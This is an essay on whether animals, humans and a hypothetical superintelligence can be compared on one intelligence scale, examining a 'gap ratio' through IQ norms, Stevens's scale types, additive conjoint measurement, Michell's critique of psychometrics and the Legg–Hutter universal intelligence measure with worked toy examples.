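# Measuring the intelligence of animals, humans and machines on one scale

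## What a common scale of intelligence is wanted for

Psychologists, students of animal behaviour and computer scientists each measure intelligence in their own ways, and some have tried to put animals, humans and machines on one scale. The best-known picture of such a scale, which comes from writing about the future of AI, is a horizontal line with a mouse near the left end, then a chimpanzee, then a dull human and Albert Einstein almost side by side, then a long empty stretch to the right. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the dangers of AI, described the line in *My Childhood Role Model*, a 2008 essay republished on the site Read the Sequences. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a version of it in a 2015 talk, which *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?* (Haas, 2015) quotes at length.

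Both men used the line to argue that the distance from the "village idiot" (their phrase) to Einstein looks like most of the scale because in daily life people deal only with other people. If that distance is really small, an AI that improves steadily should cross the human range quickly. Bostrom describes AI taking many years to reach the mouse, many more to reach the chimpanzee and then the village idiot, and only moments to pass Einstein. The empty stretch on the right also matters for power, because a machine might end up as far above humans as humans are above apes. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom points out that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and expects humanity to depend on a superintelligent machine in the same way. The Oxford Martin School's *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence* suggests that being able to switch such a machine off might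 not help much, since the other great apes would probably not fare much better against humans if every human had an off-switch at the back of the neck. The strength of these analogies depends partly on whether the gap between machines and humans would be similar in size to the gap between humans and apes.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter disputed the spacing in Yudkowsky's diagram when he saw it at a conference in 2006, saying that Einstein should be "way off on the right". The two men agreed on the order of the points but disagreed about the distances between them, and the diagram has no unit for measuring those distances.

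Reading the line as a measurement assumes that intelligence varies along one dimension, that somebody knows where each creature sits on it, and that distances along it mean something. The last assumption is the weakest. Yudkowsky means distance "in the space of brain designs", where Einstein and the village idiot are close together because they have the same brain parts, and a chimpanzee is much farther from both. In Bostrom's version, distance stands for development time. Neither kind of distance measures what a mind can do, and a small change in design might bring a large change in performance.

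Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* questions whether the range of human intelligence is narrow. It cites the researcher Katja Grace, who found that chess programs took about fifty years to go from beating the worst human players to beating the best, a long time if the range is narrow. The post then imagines a "Zoological IQ" on which a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. This scale keeps Yudkowsky's order but puts the village idiot and Einstein 150 points apart, five times the distance between the chimpanzee and the village idiot.

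### The question as a comparison of two distances

The central question is whether anyone can meaningfully compare the distance from humans to a superintelligence with the distance from apes to humans. In this report, a superintelligence is a system that greatly exceeds the best human performance in practically all cognitive domains. This wording is close to Bostrom's. His 1997 definition, which TerminalAwareness, Trenor and Sotala reproduce in a wiki entry, requires the system to be much smarter than the best human brains in fields including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills.

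"Greatly exceeds" names no amount. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, a philosopher's analysis of the idea that AI could design ever better AI, supplies one: a superintelligence is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. This is a comparison of two distances. With an ape in the mouse's place it becomes a condition on what the following sections call the gap ratio, the superintelligence–human distance divided by the human–ape distance on a given scale:

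gap ratio = (superintelligence − human) / (human − ape)

A ratio of 1 means the two gaps are equal. Chalmers's definition requires a ratio of at least 1, measured from the mouse. Bostrom has also used much simpler animals. Reason's *Will Superintelligent Machines Destroy Humanity?* quotes him comparing the superintelligence's advantage to an average human's over "a beetle or a worm".

The gap ratio can't be calculated until someone specifies which human it refers to. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* raises the same difficulty about human-level AI, since people can dispute which tasks count and which humans set the standard. The choice hardly matters on Yudkowsky's line, where all humans are close together, but it matters a good deal on the imagined Zoological IQ. For a machine at 400, the ratio is 300/80, or 3.75, when measured from the average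 person, and 200/180, or about 1.1, when measured from Einstein.

Chalmers saw that a definition of this kind depends on the choice of measure. If the argument for an intelligence explosion succeeds on one measure, he writes, there will almost certainly be a rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one, on which it fails. He would therefore accept only measures that agree well enough with intuition. That may be enough for his purpose, but it cannot settle the gap ratio, because Hofstadter and Yudkowsky had different intuitions about the spacing itself. Chalmers also shows that some arguments don't need the scale. One can restate the case for an intelligence explosion in terms of a specific capacity, such as programming ability, provided that systems with more of it can build systems with still more. The comparison with apes does need the scale, as long as it concerns overall intelligence.

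### Score, ability and difficulty

A score is the result of a test, such as 14 items right out of 20. Ability is the unobserved quantity that testers take the score to indicate. A person whose ability hasn't changed can get 14 items right on one test and 6 on a harder one. Difficulty is how much ability a task demands. Psychometricians (specialists in mental measurement) place difficulty and ability on the same scale so that they can compare a subject with a task directly.

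The link between them is the success curve, an S-shaped curve that gives the probability of success as difficulty rises or ability falls. Its usual form is the logistic function. For a subject with ability θ facing a task of difficulty b,

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

When ability equals difficulty, the exponent is zero and the probability of success is 50%. A subject whose ability is one unit above the task's difficulty succeeds about 73% of the time, two units above 88%, and three units above 95%. A subject the same distance below the difficulty fails at the same rate. The log-odds, which is the natural logarithm of the probability of success divided by the probability of failure, equals θ − b. To measure a subject's ability, a tester gives tasks of known difficulty, fits the curve to the successes and failures, and finds the difficulty at which the subject succeeds half the time.

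The scale uses log-odds because the gap between two subjects then stays the same when a task gets harder. Suppose Ann succeeds at a task 73% of the time and Bob 27%, a gap of 46 percentage points. Their log-odds are +1 and −1, so they are 2 units apart. If both then take a task that is two units harder, Ann drops to 27% and Bob to about 5%. The gap shrinks to 22 percentage points, although neither of them has changed. In log-odds they are still 2 units apart, because subtracting Bob's log-odds from Ann's cancels the difficulty of the task.

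The cancellation is a property of the model and may not hold in real data. It fails if the curve is steeper for some tasks than for others, or for apes than for humans. The method also can't pin down the ability of a subject who passes every task, because the log-odds are infinite. The tester learns only that the subject's ability is above the hardest task, or below the easiest if the subject fails them all. In practice, testers mostly estimate the "known" difficulties from how often people succeed, so the scale depends on which people were tested.

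### Why IQ cannot serve

An IQ score is a rank within a reference population, a large sample of people who took the same test. The publisher gives the test to this sample, usually grouped by age, orders the results, and assigns numbers so that they form a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. Someone with an IQ of 130 did better than about 98% of the sample. The Conversation's *Mammals, machines and mind games. Who’s the smartest?*, which argues for tests that would suit any creature or machine, describes intelligence scores as "a normalised scale relative only to the human population".

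An ape has no IQ because the sample used to set the norms contained no apes, and most of the tests depend on language, if only for the instructions. Comparative psychologists, who study cognition across species, have had to guide their subjects with rewards and penalties instead. Even if a tester avoided language by using a picture test, and a chimpanzee scored below every human in the sample, the norms would place it below the lowest rank without showing how far below.

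The top of the scale has the same fault. In a sample of 2,000 people the highest rank is one in 2,000, an IQ of about 149, and anything above that is extrapolated from the bell curve. On that curve, the highest scorer among eight billion people would have an IQ of about 195, and only one person in about 76 billion would reach 200. Slate Star Codex mentions a calculation by the physicist Stephen Hsu that genetic engineering could produce people a hundred standard deviations above average, and gives this as an IQ of about 1,000. At 15 points per standard deviation it would be 1,600, and no norm sample could be used to check which figure was right. The same blogger's *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016) uses an "augmented" IQ with rats at 10 and chimpanzees at 30, and warns in capital letters that IQ does not work this way.

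A machine that can read the questions is a harder case, because it can be ranked among humans. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) accept that current language models score above the human average on such tests, but deny that this makes them generally intelligent at a human level. They argue that skill at these puzzles is, at best, correlated with some wider capacity in humans. A sample of humans provides no evidence of the same correlation in machines. A model that scores 130 has done as well on the puzzles as people in the top 2 or 3%, but inferring more than that requires data about machines.

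### Four demands on a common scale

A scale can support the gap ratio only if a number means the same thing for every kind of subject. If a chimpanzee and a language model both score 50, they should have equal ability, and the score should not reflect the chimpanzee's boredom or the model's lack of hands. Chilson and Schwitzgebel give the examples of a server left in the desert without power and a self-driving car entered in a chess tournament. Both fail completely, but calling either failure a lack of general intelligence would be as unfair as a dolphin judging humans by their echolocation.

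The scale must also have one dimension, and this is the same two philosophers' main objection. They treat intelligence as the capacity to use information to reach many kinds of goal in many kinds of environment, and they see no principled way to weight the different kinds. A system might score 3.56 under one model and very differently under another that is about as plausible. Their argument is a bigger problem for measuring distances than for ranking. If memory and planning were the only domains, an ape might score 0 in both, a human 1 and 4, and a machine 5 and 6. The machine would beat the human, and the human the ape, however one weighted the domains. But the gap ratio would be 4 on memory, 0.5 on planning, and 1.2 on a plain average. So even a system that met the definition of superintelligence could have almost any gap ratio, unless scores in different domains rise together closely enough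 that the weights don't matter. Whether they do is an empirical question. In the discussion of *There is no IQ for AI*, one commenter strongly expects scores on different tests to correlate across language models, since larger models with more data keep doing better, but grants that this need not predict the order in which new abilities appear.

A common scale also needs units that let someone compare distances at different places on it, which takes more than a correct ordering. Slate Star Codex runs into this problem with the encephalization quotient, a measure relating brain size to body size, which is 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimpanzees and 7.5 for humans. The chimpanzee–human gap is larger than the mouse–chimpanzee gap by subtraction (5 against 2) but smaller by division (a factor of 3 against a factor of 5). The blogger does not know which to use, and he could not work it out from the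 three numbers alone. *Superintelligence 5*, a post for a reading group on Bostrom's book, finds a similar problem with multiples. It is clear what it means for a mind to run ten times as fast, but it is not obvious how to multiply the quality of a mind by ten.

Last, the scale needs tasks easy enough for apes to pass sometimes, tasks hard enough for a superintelligence to fail sometimes, and enough tasks in between to connect them. If every human fails a task and the machine always passes it, the result shows that the machine is ahead but gives only a lower limit on how far. The hardest tasks are also difficult to create, because humans must write them or at least be able to check the answers.

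### The families of framework

Algorithmic information theory, the mathematics of how briefly a computer program can describe something, offers definitions of intelligence and difficulty that need no human sample. Psychometrics fits success curves to many subjects' answers and connects different tests through the items or test-takers they share. Comparative psychology gives several species versions of the same practical problem, relying on language as little as possible. AI evaluation runs systems through sets of tasks and compares their results with people's. Game rating estimates players' strength from their wins and losses against one another, so the scale can extend above the best human as long as stronger players keep playing each other. A smaller group of proposals compares two agents directly, without tasks, by how far one can predict the other, outdo it, or give it a head start and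 still win.

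## What kind of number allows two gaps to be compared

In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to decide whether psychologists could measure human sensation. Its members argued for seven years without agreeing, mainly about what "measurement" means. One member held that a law relating the strength of a sensation to the strength of its stimulus was meaningless until someone said what it means to add sensations. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, the psychologist Stevens (1946) answered that there are several kinds of measurement. He classified a set of numbers by how they could be replaced without losing information. This also determines which scales can be used for the gap ratio.

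### Stevens's scale types

The numbers on an ordinal scale show only order, so any transformation that preserves the order is allowed. Stevens's example is the hardness of minerals. A harder mineral scratches a softer one, and the usual scale runs from talc at 1 to diamond at 10. Squaring all the numbers would put diamond at 100, but the order would still match every scratch test.

An interval scale, such as Celsius, fixes relative differences as well. The zero and the size of the degree are conventions, so the permitted transformations have the form x′ = ax + b, with a positive. Fahrenheit is 1.8 times Celsius plus 32. On a ratio scale, such as length, zero means that there is none of the thing, and only the unit is free: x′ = ax, as in changing feet to inches. (Stevens had a fourth type, the nominal scale, where numbers are only labels, like those on football shirts.)

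A scale's type depends on which relations hold among the things measured, not on the tester's choice. *Measurement* (Narens and Luce, 1986) makes this explicit by defining scale type through the symmetries of the attribute itself. Stevens thought psychologists assess intelligence on ordinal scales that "try to approximate interval scales". His 1959 version of the classification, reproduced in *S. S. Stevens Revisited*, lists raw test scores under ordinal scales, and standard scores, which include IQ scores, under interval scales with a question mark.

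Some statisticians have attacked the scheme. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, for example, Velleman and Wilkinson object to its use as a guide to analysing data. The argument about the gap ratio relies only on a narrower principle. If two sets of numbers represent the same facts equally well, and a claim is true of one set but false of the other, the claim isn't about the facts.

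### The gap ratio under a change of scale

Let A, H and S be the scores of an ape, a human and a superintelligence. Under a change of unit and zero,

(S′ − H′) / (H′ − A′) = [(aS + b) − (aH + b)] / [(aH + b) − (aA + b)]

= a(S − H) / a(H − A) = (S − H) / (H − A)

When scores are converted from one scale to another by the formula y = ax + b, the b cancels in the difference between two scores, and the a cancels in the ratio of two differences. For example, temperatures of 10, 20 and 40 °C are 50, 68 and 104 °F. The gaps are 10 and 20 degrees in Celsius and 18 and 36 degrees in Fahrenheit, so the upper gap is twice the lower on both scales.

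An arbitrary order-preserving transformation can change which of two gaps is larger, as one example shows. Suppose the ape scores 1, the human 2 and the superintelligence 4.

| Scale | Ape | Human | Superintelligence | Human–ape gap | Superintelligence–human gap | Gap ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| log₂ x | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −1/x | −1 | −0.5 | −0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

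The order is the same in every row, but the superintelligence's lead over the human can be larger than, equal to or smaller than the human's lead over the ape, depending on the row.

Every row has a natural interpretation. Suppose x is the number of puzzles a subject solves in an hour. Then log₂ x counts doublings of speed, and 1/x is the time per puzzle, with a minus sign added so that better subjects score higher. The ape takes 60 minutes per puzzle, the human 30 and the superintelligence 15, so the human is 30 minutes faster than the ape, but the superintelligence is only 15 minutes faster than the human. The count of puzzles is on a ratio scale, but as an indicator of ability it is ordinal until someone shows that equal differences in speed correspond to equal differences in ability.

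Order alone allows any positive gap ratio. For any positive number r, scoring the ape 0, the human 1 and the superintelligence 1 + r keeps the order and makes the gap ratio r. This is why Yudkowsky's line and the Zoological IQ could put every creature in the same order but space them so differently.

### "How many times as intelligent" and "is this gap larger"

People also describe a superintelligence as some number of times as intelligent as a human. That claim needs a ratio scale, which has a true zero. If an animal, a human and a machine score 1, 2 and 4, the machine is twice as intelligent as the human. Adding 10 to every score reduces that ratio to 14/12, or about 1.17, but the gap between machine and human is still twice the gap between human and animal. Similarly, 20 °C is only about 3.5% higher than 10 °C on the Kelvin scale, which starts at absolute zero, even though the Celsius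 number is twice as large.

Comparing two gaps in intelligence doesn't require a zero point. Stevens saw no need to say what zero intelligence would be, because the attributes psychologists measure in people usually lie far above zero compared with how much people vary. That reason might not apply to a scale that runs from apes to superintelligence.

Determining which of two gaps is larger requires even less than an interval scale. A tester only has to put the two differences in order, without knowing their ratio. For example, if the superintelligence's score falls from 4 to 3.5, the gap ratio falls from 2 to 1.5, but the upper gap is still larger. Chalmers's definition of superintelligence requires a gap ratio of at least 1, so this ordering is enough to apply it.

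### Testing whether differences add up

The obvious way to order differences is to ask people to judge them. Gustav Fechner, who founded the experimental study of sensation in the nineteenth century, instead found series of stimuli in which each was just noticeably stronger than the one before. He took each step as one unit of sensation and counted the steps. Michell (1997), in *Quantitative science and the definition of measurement in psychology*, points out that counting the steps as equal units assumes that they add up, which Fechner never checked.

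Michell takes a test of whether differences in loudness add up from the mathematician Otto Hölder's 1901 work. A listener hears two separate series of tones, A, B, C and X, Y, Z, each getting quieter. Suppose she judges the difference in loudness between A and B equal to that between X and Y, and the difference between B and C equal to that between Y and Z. If the differences add up, she must also judge the difference between A and C equal to that between X and Z. She may instead judge them unequal, which would show that the differences do not add up.

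Gaps in intelligence are hard to compare by human judgment. People already disagree about the distances on Yudkowsky's line, and nobody has much basis for judging differences among minds far above their own.

### Additive conjoint measurement

In 1964 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey published a method that doesn't require anyone to judge differences. It applies when two factors affect an outcome that one can only rank. *The Conjoint Measurement Problem* (Johnston, 1966) explains it with a console that has one dial for a tone's frequency and another for its intensity. A listener says only which of two tones is louder. The experimenter turns the frequency dial up a little, returns it, and finds the turn of the intensity dial that makes the tone just as loud as the frequency turn did. Those two turns count as one unit each. If the factors add, two units of frequency,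 two units of intensity, and one unit of each should all sound equally loud. If those three tones don't sound equally loud, no choice of units will make the factors add.

For a scale of intelligence the two factors are ability and difficulty, and the outcome is the success rate. Here are some invented results:

| Success rate | Easy tasks | Medium tasks | Hard tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ape | 92% | 50% | 18% |
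| Human | 97% | 73% | 38% |
| Superintelligence | 99% | 95% | 82% |

The method uses only the order of the nine percentages. The subjects must keep the same order in every column and the tasks the same order in every row, which they do here. That is enough to rank them but says nothing about spacing. The condition that bears on spacing is double cancellation:

1. The ape does at least as well on medium tasks as the human does on hard ones (50% against 38%). If success depends on ability minus difficulty, the step from medium to hard is at least as large as the human–ape gap.
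2. The human does at least as well on easy tasks as the superintelligence does on medium ones (97% against 95%). The step from easy to medium is therefore at least as large as the superintelligence–human gap.
3. Adding the steps, the whole distance from easy to hard is at least as large as the whole distance from ape to superintelligence. So the ape must do at least as well on easy tasks as the superintelligence does on hard ones. It does, by 92% to 82%.

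Changing the last cell from 82% to 94% leaves every row and column in order and the two premises true, but it makes the conclusion false. No assignment of abilities and difficulties can reproduce the new table by subtraction, even after an order-preserving rescaling of the percentages. Perline, Wright and Wainer (1979), in *The Rasch Model as Additive Conjoint Measurement*, ask the general question of whether such a rescaling of the outcome can remove the interaction between the factors. In the altered table it can't, because the tasks that are hard for apes and humans are hardly any harder than the medium ones for the machine. A machine whose strengths differ from those of animals could easily produce results like these.

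A larger table gives a stricter test. Four subjects and four tasks allow 16 such checks, and five of each allow 100. Luce and Tukey's other axioms require that the outcomes form a consistent order, that for any result one can find a task on which a given other subject would match it, and that no gap is so large that repeated equal steps never cover it. From all of these together they proved that ability and difficulty each have an interval scale, with a common unit. (The Rasch model, a success curve with the same steepness for every task, has a claim to be a probabilistic version of this.)

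If the axioms hold, two comparisons in the table are enough to order the gaps. The ape does better on medium tasks than the human does on hard ones, so the step from medium to hard is larger than the human–ape gap. The human does worse on medium tasks (73%) than the superintelligence does on hard ones (82%), so the same step is smaller than the superintelligence–human gap. The superintelligence–human gap is therefore larger than the human–ape gap. Subtracting percentages would not have shown this, since the gaps in the medium column are 23 and 22 points.

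Finding the gap ratio requires a series of increasingly hard tasks. The tester starts with task 0 and finds a harder task 1 on which humans do exactly as well as apes do on task 0. The step in difficulty between the two tasks equals the human–ape gap. The tester then finds a task 2 on which humans do as well as apes do on task 1, and so on. If the superintelligence does as well on task 5 as humans do on task 0, the gap ratio is 5.

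In practice, apes soon fail almost every trial as the tasks get harder. If the human–ape gap is two units of log-odds, apes who pass 88% of trials on task 0 pass half on task 1, 12% on task 2 and about 2% on task 3. A tester would need many trials to distinguish their pass rate on task 4 from zero, or would need other subjects whose abilities lie between those of apes and humans.

Even when every axiom holds, the choice between an additive and a multiplicative scale is a convention. Luce and Narens (1983) note that the same conjoint ordering can be represented equally well by multiplying two numbers, as physicists usually do, or by adding their logarithms. Abilities of 0, 1 and 2 on the additive scale become about 1, 2.7 and 7.4 on a multiplicative one, so the ratio of the second gap to the first goes from 1 to 2.7. The number of rungs on the ladder is the same either way, but calling that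 number the gap ratio means choosing the additive form, and anyone who reports a gap ratio should state that choice.

### Whether ability is a quantity at all

Joel Michell, a psychologist at the University of Sydney, has argued for decades that his profession skipped this kind of checking. In his 1997 article, he holds that calling an attribute quantitative means claiming that its levels differ by amounts and that those amounts add up. This is an empirical claim, and it may be false. For length, we can check part of it by laying rods end to end in either order. Anyone who claims to measure ability should have some evidence that ability has this structure before devising tests to put numbers on it. Charles Spearman, who proposed a general factor of intelligence in 1904, tested how many abilities were involved in a set of tasks, but not whether those abilities came in amounts.

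Michell blames Stevens for making the omission respectable. Stevens defined measurement as assigning numerals to things according to rules, a definition that almost any scoring procedure meets. Of 44 books that Michell found in a university's psychology library, 39 gave a definition of this form. None gave anything like the physicist's definition, which is estimating the ratio of a magnitude to a unit. Michell (2000) later called psychometrics a pathology of science because it had failed to test its main hypothesis and had disguised the failure.

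If he is right about intelligence, the gap ratio has a serious problem. An attribute can have an order without having amounts, as military rank does. A colonel outranks a major and a major outranks a captain, but there is no fact about which step is larger. If intelligence were like this, the question of how the two gaps compare would have no answer.

One reply is that a scale can begin as a convention and be justified later by its usefulness. Early users of thermometers treated equal expansions of a liquid as equal steps of temperature long before they had a theory to justify it, and Stevens accepted numbers that represent "facts and conventions" as measurement. Michell grants that the evidence for temperature being a quantity is entirely indirect, so he can't demand that psychologists combine abilities directly, the way rods are laid end to end to add their lengths.

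Thermometers with different liquids, marked to agree at the freezing and boiling points of water, give fairly similar readings in between, and physicists later found a definition of temperature that doesn't depend on any particular liquid. By contrast, the three equally natural conventions for the puzzle scores gave gap ratios of 2, 1 and 0.5, so the answer depends on which convention is chosen. A test's usefulness doesn't help much in choosing one, because a test can predict who will do well at school even if its scores only rank people. A convention would deserve some trust if others, chosen independently, gave similar gap ratios.

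Borsboom and Mellenbergh (2004), in *Why Psychometrics is not Pathological*, offer a stronger defence. They concede Michell's point about classical test theory, the older approach that defines a person's true score as the average over infinitely many imaginary repetitions of the test. No result could contradict that definition. But item response theory, which fits curves relating ability to the chance of a correct answer, assumes an unobserved ability and derives predictions that can fail. Psychometricians regularly reject such models for fitting badly. Testing a model's fit tests together the assumptions that ability is a quantity, that only one ability matters, and that the curves have a particular shape. A bad fit doesn't reveal which assumption is wrong, but they reply that no science tests its hypotheses in isolation.

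They also deny that measurement requires double cancellation. Very intelligent people might find one item harder than another, perhaps because they overcomplicate their answer to it, while everyone else finds it easier. That would break additivity, but ability could still be a real quantity, and the item would still carry information about it. A failed test is therefore stronger evidence against this way of building the scale than against the quantity itself.

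Michell (2004) answered that these models' claim to measurement rests entirely on their weakest part, the assumption that errors follow a particular distribution. *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science* (Michell, 2008) still concluded that item response modelling had not seriously tested the hypothesis. The chapter *Measurement Theory* in an online psychometrics textbook still presents the dispute as important.

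Michell's point about errors is clearest in a case without any, where every subject passes all the tasks below a certain difficulty and fails all those above it. The results would then only put the subjects and tasks in order. The distances between them come from how success rates fall as tasks get harder, and so depend on what one assumes about the curves relating success to ability. If each task may have its own rising curve of any shape, one can stretch the ability scale at will, bend the curves to match, and predict exactly the same success rates, so a good fit is no evidence about distances.

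The objection is much weaker if all the curves must have the same shape and differ only in position. The tester doesn't have to assume what that shape is, because double cancellation checks the consequences of a shared shape using only the order of the success rates. Borsboom and Mellenbergh think perfectly parallel curves are extremely unlikely in any real set of items, since the differences in steepness would have to be exactly zero. So a tester can realistically hope only for curves that are nearly parallel across apes, humans and machines. With small departures from parallel, a gap ratio of 5 might stay above 1, but a ratio of 1.1 could easily fall below it.

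## Defining intelligence without reference to humans: the Legg–Hutter measure

Additive conjoint measurement builds a scale from the results of particular subjects on particular tasks. Another approach is to define intelligence mathematically for every possible agent and then ask where apes, humans and machines fall. The AI researchers Legg and Hutter gave the best-known definition of this kind in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They wanted an absolute measure rather than a rank within a population, like IQ, because any population of machines would keep changing as technology advanced.

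Legg and Hutter reviewed psychologists' definitions of intelligence and reduced them to one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then translated each part of it into mathematics.

### Agents, environments and rewards

An agent is anything that receives signals and chooses actions, such as a program, an animal or a person pressing buttons on a keyboard. Formally, it is a function, π, that takes the whole history so far and gives a probability for each possible next action. The environment, μ, takes the same history and gives a probability for each possible next observation and reward. The two take turns. The definition doesn't depend on how the agent works internally, so an enormous look-up table of good moves would count as intelligent. Legg and Hutter accept this because they care about what a system can do.

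A reward is a number between 0 and 1 that indicates how good the agent's situation is. Rewards let a tester guide an agent that may not understand instructions, as they do with animals. The agent always tries to collect reward, and each environment has its own rule for giving it, so the same set-up covers a chess game and a search for food. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the player guesses how many heads will come up on two coins and wins a dollar for a correct guess. With fair coins, the best policy is to always guess one head, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, a good agent notices after some rounds and changes its guess. A drawback of using rewards, familiar from animal experiments, is that an agent that never works out what the task is gets the same low score as one that understands the task but can't do it. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*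 (2025) represents goals with more general utility functions instead of a sum of rewards.

The next step is to combine the rewards from one environment into a single number. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per turn, while another earns 0.2 per turn for 80 turns of exploration and 1.0 per turn after that. After 100 turns the quick agent leads by 90 to 36. After 1,000 turns the explorer leads by 936 to 900. The usual way to balance early and late rewards is to shrink each later reward by a constant factor. With a factor of 0.95, however, an agent has little reason to plan more than about 20 turns ahead, and some tasks need longer plans. Legg and Hutter instead admit only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1, so that each environment sets its own balance between early and late. The agent's score in environment μ is its expected total reward:

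V(μ,π) = E(r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …) ≤ 1

### Weighting the environments

Legg and Hutter define the "wide range of environments" as every environment of this kind whose probabilities a computer could calculate. No computer could run a test in any other environment, and most of the others would have no structure for an agent to learn. The environments can still involve chance, since a program can calculate the odds of a coin toss without predicting the result.

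There are infinitely many such environments, and equal weights would add up to infinity, so some must count for more than others. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple ones, citing Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data. Intelligence tests already rely on this principle. A test-taker who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 is expected to continue with 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the first four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth.

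Legg and Hutter measure simplicity using Kolmogorov complexity, K, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given object. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it. A typical random string of the same length has no description much shorter than itself. K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that specifies environment μ. The programs run on a reference machine, which must be universal, meaning that it can imitate any other computer when given a suitable translating program.

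Each additional bit halves an environment's weight. The reason is that a bit has two possible values, so random coin tosses would spell out a particular 10-bit program once in 1,024 attempts. Multiplying the agent's score in each environment by the weight and adding the results gives the agent's universal intelligence, Υ (the Greek capital upsilon):

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(μ,π)

One can read Υ as the total reward an agent should expect in an environment chosen at random, with simpler environments more likely. Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), uses this reading and treats an agent's intelligence as its value in one weighted mixture of environments.

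A complex environment isn't necessarily difficult, since it may give the maximum reward whatever the agent does. Legg and Hutter weight environments by complexity rather than difficulty because Occam's razor concerns how likely an explanation is, and a hard problem may have a simple explanation. Another drawback is that no program can calculate K for every object. One can replace K with Levin complexity, which also counts running time and is computable.

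Legg and Hutter could rank some simple agents without calculating K. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, gets a very low score, because chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many and Deep Blue can do nothing else. A basic learner that records which action has brought the most reward after each observation should score higher. A learner that also remembers the previous turn should do better than that, and one that plans two turns ahead should do better still. For more complicated agents, it is usually difficult to prove which of two scores higher. Legg and Hutter didn't know what a human would score. They suspected that it might not be much higher than the scores of some learning algorithms, because much of the brain is specialised for human senses.

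### AIXI, the top of the scale

AIXI, an agent Hutter had defined in 2000, gets the highest possible score on the measure. It starts with every computable environment as a hypothesis, weighted by simplicity. After each turn it adjusts the weights according to how well each hypothesis predicted what happened. It then considers every possible course of future interaction and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. No computer can run AIXI, because it needs K and an infinite amount of calculation. No real system can therefore reach its score, although one could in principle come arbitrarily close by storing AIXI's first moves in a huge table.

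Legg and Hutter still think about machine intelligence in this way. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Legg and Hutter co-wrote, treats "Universal AI" as the theoretical endpoint of a continuum that runs through human-level AI and superintelligence.

The Legg–Hutter measure, Υ, suits the gap ratio better than a count of solved puzzles does, because Legg and Hutter define intelligence as expected reward instead of using reward as an indicator of something hidden. Once someone has fixed the reference machine, the distances between agents are differences in expected reward, so the gap ratio has a definite value.

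### A gap ratio from three environments

As a made-up example of the calculation, suppose there are only three environments, whose shortest programs are 2, 5 and 10 bits long.

| Environment | Shortest program | Weight | Ape's reward | Human's reward | Superintelligence's reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| B | 5 bits | 1/32 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| C | 10 bits | 1/1,024 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

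The weighted rewards sum to about 0.2313 for the ape, 0.2503 for the human and 0.2540 for the superintelligence. The human scores 0.0190 above the ape, but the superintelligence scores only 0.0037 above the human, so the gap ratio is about 0.19.

If another reference machine has a 10-bit program for A and a 2-bit program for C, the scores become 0.0071, 0.1009 and 0.2540, the gaps become 0.0938 and 0.1531, and the gap ratio is about 1.63. The superintelligence is now farther above the human than the human is above the ape, although all three agents behave as before.

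The reason is that B and C give very different ratios. A doesn't matter, because all three agents do equally well there. In B, the superintelligence is only 0.1 above the human and the human is 0.6 above the ape, a ratio of about 0.17. In C, the same gaps are 0.6 and 0.3, a ratio of 2. The overall ratio falls between these two values, and where it falls depends on the weights of B and C. B has 32 times the weight of C on the original machine, but after the swap C has 8 times the weight of B.

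### Why "up to a constant" does not help

The standard reply to worries about the reference machine is that the choice makes only a limited difference. If one universal machine can imitate another using a translating program of c bits, then any program for the second machine also runs on the first with c extra bits. Complexities measured on the two machines therefore differ by at most a constant, which is the same for every object. *Realism about the external world* (2026) reports that theorists therefore treat the choice of machine as largely insignificant and prove only theorems that are true on every machine.

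The constant matters little when comparing very long strings, because 8 bits is a tiny fraction of a million. It also matters little in prediction, because a program that predicts a sequence by weighting hypotheses according to their simplicity makes a limited total number of mistakes, and changing the machine changes that limit only by a constant.

In Υ, however, the length of the program is an exponent, so a difference of 8 bits can multiply or divide a weight by 256. The shortest programs carry most of the weight, and a few bits matter most for these. The swap in the toy case changed no program's length by more than 8 bits, the size of one typed character and far less than a translator between two ordinary programming languages would need. The theorem still limits the change in any agent's score to a factor of 256. The ape's score fell by a factor of about 32, within that limit, yet the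 gap ratio went from far below 1 to well above it. If only statements that hold on every machine count, as in *Realism about the external world*, then "the gap ratio is greater than 1" doesn't count.

Legg and Hutter acknowledged that changing the reference machine could change the relative intelligence of agents. They suggested allowing only simple reference machines, and expected the remaining effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents.

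Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, later proved how bad the effect can be without such a limit. They score agents by discounted reward, with scores strictly between 0 and 1. Their proofs use the fact that any environment can be given nearly all the weight, with the rest spread over the others as before, and the weights will still correspond to a universal machine.

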